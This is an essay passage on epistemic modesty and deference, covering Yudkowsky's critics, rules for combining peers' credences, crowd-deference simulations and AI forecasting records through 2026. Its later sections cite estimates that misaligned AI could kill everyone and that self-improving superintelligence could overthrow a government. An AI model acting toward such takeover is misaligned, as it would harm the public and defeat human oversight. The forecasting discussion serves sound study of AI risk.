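Alexander called Yudkowsky's demands for a formal theory of modesty and for modest people who outperform others "very artificial goalposts", because, he argued, the point of modesty is to avoid losses. "Every time my father doesn't buy a time-share, modesty has triumphed," he wrote. In a comparison he admitted was uncharitable, he likened Yudkowsky to the rich author of an investment book who advises everyone to buy stocks because Warren Buffett did. Nobody becomes a billionaire by not buying stocks, so a search for great successes will always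 favour risk-takers, however many of them went broke. This answers the demand for modest people who outperform others but leaves the demand for a formal theory unmet.

More charitably, Alexander supposed that Yudkowsky was writing for unusually rational people, who defer too much. He agreed that most of the book's readers probably were unusually rational. But he compared such a book to one that tells its readers they are great at investing and comes in a package marked for delivery only to Buffett. The advice is sound if Buffett receives it, but it doesn't help readers find out whether they are Buffett. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a related complaint in his otherwise glowing *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017). Yudkowsky recounts advice he gave to various people but leaves out the details of their situations, which could make the same advice good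 or terrible.

Alexander still recommends the book, joking that readers should defer to well-known reviewers. He doesn't propose his own rule for when people should trust their own judgment.

### Forecasting tournaments

A fair test of modesty would count both the losses it prevents and the opportunities it causes people to miss. Forecasting tournaments come close, because they score every prediction, bold or cautious. *Book review* (2017), on the blog Bayesian Investor, had already compared Yudkowsky's doubts about the outside view with the advice of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied superforecasters. Yudkowsky says the outside view fails in novel situations. Tetlock found that superforecasters look for comparable cases even when an event seems unique, and then balance the outside view with the inside view.

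A commenter under Yudkowsky's chapter on modesty suggested that he enter a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and try to qualify as a superforecaster. The commenter said that in earlier tournaments a careful aggregate of many people's forecasts had beaten almost every individual, and that those who beat it had mostly been lucky and couldn't do it again. Others replied that superforecasters outperform the average participant year after year, and that it should be possible to know that you are one. The commenter agreed, and thought superforecasters should usually give little weight to everyone else's forecasts, which Tetlock had described as 10 to 30 times less useful.

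Lewis could accept all of this, since he gives more weight to people with better records. The remaining dispute was whether to give people extra weight for how they reason, for instance because they use Bayes's rule or revise their forecasts often. This is a version of Hanson's open question that a tournament could settle.

The commenters also argued about what respect for a peer requires. Suppose two equally reliable forecasters both start at 0.5, see independent evidence, and each arrive at 0.7. Each has evidence that moved the odds from even to 7 to 3. If they give each other's evidence the same weight as their own, the combined evidence moves the odds to 49 to 9, and both end up with a credence of about 0.84. If they average their credences instead, they stay at 0.7, as though neither had learned anything from the other.

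The answer depends on the odds they started from and how much evidence they share. If both had read the same report, 0.7 would be right. If two people each give a fair die a one in six chance of landing on six, multiplying their odds of 1 to 5 gives 1 to 25, which is absurd. When their evidence is independent, they should multiply the two odds and divide by the odds they both started from, which leaves the die at 1 to 5.

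Philosophers had already studied rules of this kind. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) showed that their rules agree with Bayesian reasoning under a simple assumption about what a peer's credence indicates. They use the term "synergy" for the way two opinions can reinforce each other. For example, suppose you and someone else both started at 50 per cent, and separate evidence has moved you to 95 per cent and them to 90. Learning their credence should raise yours to about 99.4 per cent, whereas averaging would lower it to 92.5.

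Multiplying the experts' odds can help an outsider even when the experts disagree, as Pettigrew and Weisberg argue in *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024). If one expert is at 0.9 and another at 0.4, again with separate evidence and a common start at 0.5, the combined odds are 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent. Under Lewis's rule of thumb, the outsider would have had little confidence in any answer. However, the calculation takes both experts' credences at face value, so if the one at 0.9 is merely overconfident, the outsider will be too.

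Tournament organisers use a cruder version of the same idea, called extremising, which pushes the average forecast further from 50 per cent. According to one commenter, this improves the forecasts of ordinary participants but worsens those of superforecasters. The challenger took this as a sign that superforecasters were modest, and had already learned from one another and made the adjustment themselves. The other commenter thought they might instead have ignored weaker forecasters. Both explanations fit the result, so it doesn't favour modesty or its critics.

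### Using the arguments to choose your peers

John Halstead had argued with Lewis about whether a philosopher's views on vagueness could count against that philosopher's judgement of vagueness. A few years later, he returned to the point with a simpler case. Suppose you want to know whether sleeping pills work, and you regard Geoff and Hilda as equally good judges. If you learned that Geoff relies on homeopathy when he discusses other medicines, Lewis would let you trust him less about sleeping pills. But if Geoff first brings up homeopathy while explaining his view of sleeping pills, then on a strict reading of Lewis you must still treat him as Hilda's equal. Halstead sees no reason for the difference, because in both cases you have learned that Geoff is a worse judge of medicine than you thought.

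Halstead denies that demoting Geoff gives your own opinion extra weight because it is yours. Your reason for demoting him is that homeopathy is unscientific, not that you believe it is. If you turned out to be wrong about homeopathy, you would agree that you shouldn't have demoted him. Halstead admits that people can abuse the freedom to demote others in this way. A mercantilist, who thinks a country grows rich by exporting more than it imports, could use it to dismiss every trade economist. Halstead attributes that to ordinary bad reasoning, which Lewis's restriction wouldn't fix, since the mercantilist could still dismiss those economists on every other question.

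Halstead's argument seems right, but how much you should lower your trust in someone depends on how often reliable people make the argument you object to. Good judges of medicine almost never appeal to homeopathy, so Geoff's appeal to it is strong evidence against him. Many able philosophers hold the theory of vagueness that Halstead rejects, so holding it is hardly evidence against them. The mercantilist also errs here, because most people who understand trade accept the arguments he finds foolish.

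Choosing experts without looking at the arguments has its own risks. One commenter on Halstead's post observed that educated Americans seemed to treat anyone with a medical degree as an authority on how indoor air carries viruses, which is a question about fluid dynamics. An outsider who can't follow the arguments may still learn something from how closely people's answers agree. Pfänder and colleagues (2025), in *How Wise Is the Crowd?*, imagine someone in ancient Greece who hears Eratosthenes' figure for the circumference of the earth. If other people measured it independently and got nearly the same figure, the listener would have a reason to believe them all, since they are unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance. The researchers tested this inference with large simulated populations and with human participants. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *The Crowding of Wisdom*,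 agreement strongly predicted accuracy, and people who knew only that an answer was common tended to think that those who gave it were competent.

### When everyone defers

Agreement is much weaker evidence when people have copied one another. A comment posted under Lewis's essay years later describes a simulation of this problem. Members of a crowd take turns guessing a cow's weight, and each announces a mixture of their own observation and the average of earlier guesses. At 80 per cent deference, that average makes up 80 per cent of each new guess. The commenter found that the crowd still approaches the true weight unless everyone defers completely, but more deference slows it down.

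The table gives typical errors calculated for a crowd of 100 in which the first person relies only on their own observation. Each is a fraction of the error in a single observation.

| Deference | Error of the crowd's average after 100 guesses | Error of the next person's guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

At 90 per cent deference, the first person's observation still makes up about two thirds of the average after a hundred guesses, because everyone since has mostly repeated it. Individuals do best at fairly high levels of deference, around 78 per cent in the commenter's runs, but the crowd's average is then much worse than if nobody deferred. Below that level, any one person would do even better by ignoring their own observation and giving the current average as their guess. The commenter compares this to a prisoner's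 dilemma, in which each person gains by contributing nothing but the group suffers if everyone does so.

The dilemma arises because each simulated person can give only one number. If all hundred followed Lewis's advice and announced their impressions instead, anyone could privately adopt the average, which would have an error of 0.10, a quarter of the smallest error in the last column of the table.

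## AI forecasts as a test of deference, 2017 to 2026

Both sides of the 2017 dispute used AI as evidence. In the first chapter of his book, Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 many people were making AI more capable, but almost nobody was working on alignment, the problem of designing AI whose goals stay safe as it grows more powerful. Anyone who trusted academics to take up every worthwhile problem would have concluded that there was nothing useful to do. Yudkowsky worked on alignment anyway, and interest in it later grew. Lewis, who defended modesty, also counted AI as the rationalists' one big success.

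Yudkowsky lost a bet with his friend John because AI improved faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected. He had still picked out an important problem early, so a person could reasonably defer to him about the problem's importance but not about the pace of AI progress.

In 2017 it wasn't obvious whom to ask about the speed of AI progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, discussed whether they could foresee it at all. Experts in politics had predicted less accurately than crude extrapolations. But long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been very regular, and the paper suggested that AI researchers might be able to use similar trends in their forecasts.

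### Deferring to Yudkowsky

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought this was frightening people partly because Yudkowsky was the one saying it. Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that nobody should defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe this century was a low to mid single-digit percentage.

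Garfinkel supported this with Yudkowsky's past predictions, two of which had plainly failed. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

In another example, a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing an AI that would improve its own code and soon transform the world without much computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and both have since been central to AI progress. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had gaps too large to justify his credence in doom of around 50 per cent.

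Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked bad predictions and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. His list therefore doesn't show how often Yudkowsky is right. At most, it is evidence that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic forecasts with too much confidence. Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't done enough to defend his conclusion about how much to defer.

One commenter compared the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's school essays. Yudkowsky had long told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and he had presented the 2001 forecast as only a guess. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age devote years of their lives to such a belief, and that this one closely resembled what Yudkowsky was now saying about AI. A failed forecast remains part of a forecaster's record even after he disavows it, though evidence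 that he has learned from it should count in his favour.

The best reply came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident. Ngo argued that few people make big claims early in a difficult subject, and that for those who do, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". More cautious people look better because they have said less. Comparing records this way also favours people who publish their all-things-considered beliefs over those who publish their impressions, even though Lewis had asked people to publish their impressions. Readers who use such records to choose whom to trust may end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others.

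Garfinkel replied that whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative is a separate question from whether his credences deserve unusual weight. This seems right, because the first person to take a theory seriously may be a poor judge of how probable it is. By 2022 the people in this discussion already took the risk from AI seriously, and they wanted to know whether its probability was 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

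Ngo doubted that the exact figure would change many decisions. Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, argued that it would affect the case for preventing a pandemic that could wipe out humanity, since that work is only worthwhile if AI doesn't wipe out humanity anyway. A 50 per cent chance of doom from AI halves the value of the work, and a 99.99 per cent chance, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, divides it by 10,000.

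Suppose you give Yudkowsky's forecast 30 per cent of the weight and the rest to someone who puts the chance of surviving AI at 50 per cent. A straight average of the two gives a 35 per cent chance of survival, so the pandemic work keeps most of its value. A geometric average of the odds gives about 6 per cent. The choice of averaging rule therefore changes the value of the work sixfold, although Lewis expected it to make little difference.

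### The persuasion tournament

In June 2022, the same month that Garfinkel assessed one person's record, the Forecasting Research Institute began a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 superforecasters and experts for forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and paid bonuses for persuading other participants. The Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) that the median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few participants changed their minds during four months of argument.

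A modest reader of those results would have had to choose between two groups that each had a good claim to be the expert class. The experts knew more about the subjects, but they were not a neutral sample. About 42 per cent of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which is known for its concern about extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had excellent records, but those records covered questions that resolved within about two years.

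By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four concerned AI benchmarks. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
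| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depend heavily on how fast language models improved, which surprised nearly everyone. If they amount to a single result, the evidence is nearer 3 to 1.

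Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. On these questions, as on AI, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Trusting specialists about their own technology would therefore not have been a reliable way to choose between the groups in 2022.

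The tournament also gave some support for deferring to crowds, since the median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. However, the median didn't clearly beat a rule that extended the current trend, which is an outside view that involves no deference. Individual forecasters did worse than that rule.

We can't tell from these results which group is right about extinction. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Those estimates may also depend on how the question is worded. A commenter on the 2023 announcement pointed out that when the researchers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by six orders of magnitude. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording,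 but the tournament didn't test this.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had started a similar experiment a year earlier. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters recruited through the company Hypermind underestimated progress on AI benchmarks the most. Machine learning researchers also underestimated it, but their forecasts had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to the public, made the best-calibrated forecasts. The experiment therefore counts against relying on superforecasters about AI, but not against relying on forecasting crowds in general.

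### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

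Todd included his own forecasts, most of which he had made for a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. He had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. If Todd had moved towards the other forecasters, as modesty recommends among peers, he would have been further off.

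Todd traces many of his errors to compromising between two trends. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would continue at the new rate or return to the old one. He often forecast halfway between the two, and progress followed the faster trend. Like Adam and Beatrice's 0.6, his compromise was less accurate than the better of the two figures it replaced. Todd says that he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

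AI experts as a group were bad at forecasting AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted anything like this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his prediction "pure fantasy".

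So a modest person who relied on AI researchers would have done better than one who relied on superforecasters, but would still have been wrong by nearly three decades about mathematics. Relying on company leaders would have worked better, but in early 2025 there were good reasons not to. They raise money from investors, who pay more when they expect fast progress. But like Lewis's drug companies, they may still know more than their critics, because they see their unreleased models first. It is hard to know beforehand how much to discount what they say, and Todd could calculate his figure of six to 18 months only afterwards.

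Some forecasters outside the companies were even bolder. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Their revenue forecast, however, was too low. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when, by Todd's account, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

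Forecasters who tend to expect fast progress look wise after a period of fast progress. Yudkowsky's forecasts of 1999 and 2001 showed the same tendency, and they looked foolish a decade later. This is one reason why bold forecasters look unreliable on Garfinkel's list but good on Todd's scorecard. The bold forecasts were also not right about everything. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now.

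Lewis said Yudkowsky's position requires that experts fail fairly often and that outsiders can tell when they do. The record on AI is good evidence for the first requirement. It gives less support to the second, because most of the people who saw that the consensus underestimated the pace of progress also underestimated it themselves. Todd, for example, had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

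### Patel, Erdil and the next few years

In the autumn of 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, began to expect faster AI progress. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

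Patel's main argument compares AI research with mathematics. AI now solves well-defined mathematical problems by being very persistent and connecting ideas from different fields, although the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that it shows little sign of asking powerful new questions. Mathematicians care about this weakness because they want to understand their subject. AI companies mostly want to know which methods train better models, and they can find out by testing the methods. Patel therefore expects the weakness to matter much less in AI research.

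A reader who used AI at work every day objected that he was seeing nothing of the kind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agreed that current models can't learn in ways that many jobs require, and said he had been arguing this himself for a year and a half.

On 27 November Patel hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) presents their main disagreement as whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed stock of computing power and roughly fixed data. If it can, a decade of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance of this in the next three years, and Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about something similar in 2008. Yudkowsky's scenario of an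 AI built in a basement now looks wrong, but nobody has yet settled whether AI can rapidly improve itself.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, also gave estimates that month. In 2022 both Ngo and Garfinkel had recommended his list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. The figure in this table comes from Patel's summary of Christiano's view, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

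| Forecaster | Event | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Self-improvement makes AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | The same | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | Within a year | About 33% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expected, no figure |
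| Erdil | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% |

Lewis's rule of thumb is to have little confidence in any answer when experts disagree. Erdil and Kokotajlo gave probabilities for the same event, so the rule is easy to apply. Taking Kokotajlo's figure as 50 per cent, the average is 35 per cent, and a geometric average of the odds gives 33 per cent. You might give Kokotajlo twice as much weight because *AI 2027* has held up better than most forecasts, but that would raise the straight average only to 40 per cent. His record on benchmarks and revenue is also weak evidence about whether AI can improve itself without more computing power.

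Under the rule, Patel would keep his new view as an impression and set his all-things-considered belief near these figures. Even someone with little confidence in either answer is left with about a one in three chance of an enormous change within a little over two years. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between them was not huge and that the world needs a plan either way.

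The other rows can't go into the average. Averaging Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 to get 2035 would give a date for neither event. Full automation presumably includes physical work, so it could come long after AI matches the best experts. If full automation can't come before expert-level AI, Erdil's 2040 implies only that he expects expert-level AI by 2040, which is compatible with Patel's date. Christiano's figure is also conditional, so someone who gave the same answer but expected governments to slow AI down would have a lower unconditional probability.

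Even the first row contains a difference of this kind. Patel asked about the period before 2029, which was about 25 months away, but Erdil answered for the next three years. If the risk is spread evenly, a 20 per cent chance over three years means a chance of about 14 per cent before 2029.

For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots that AI can control well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo would presumably expect at least as much, so those successes would do little to show which of them is the better guide. Kokotajlo also expects superintelligence that year, but Erdil disagrees.
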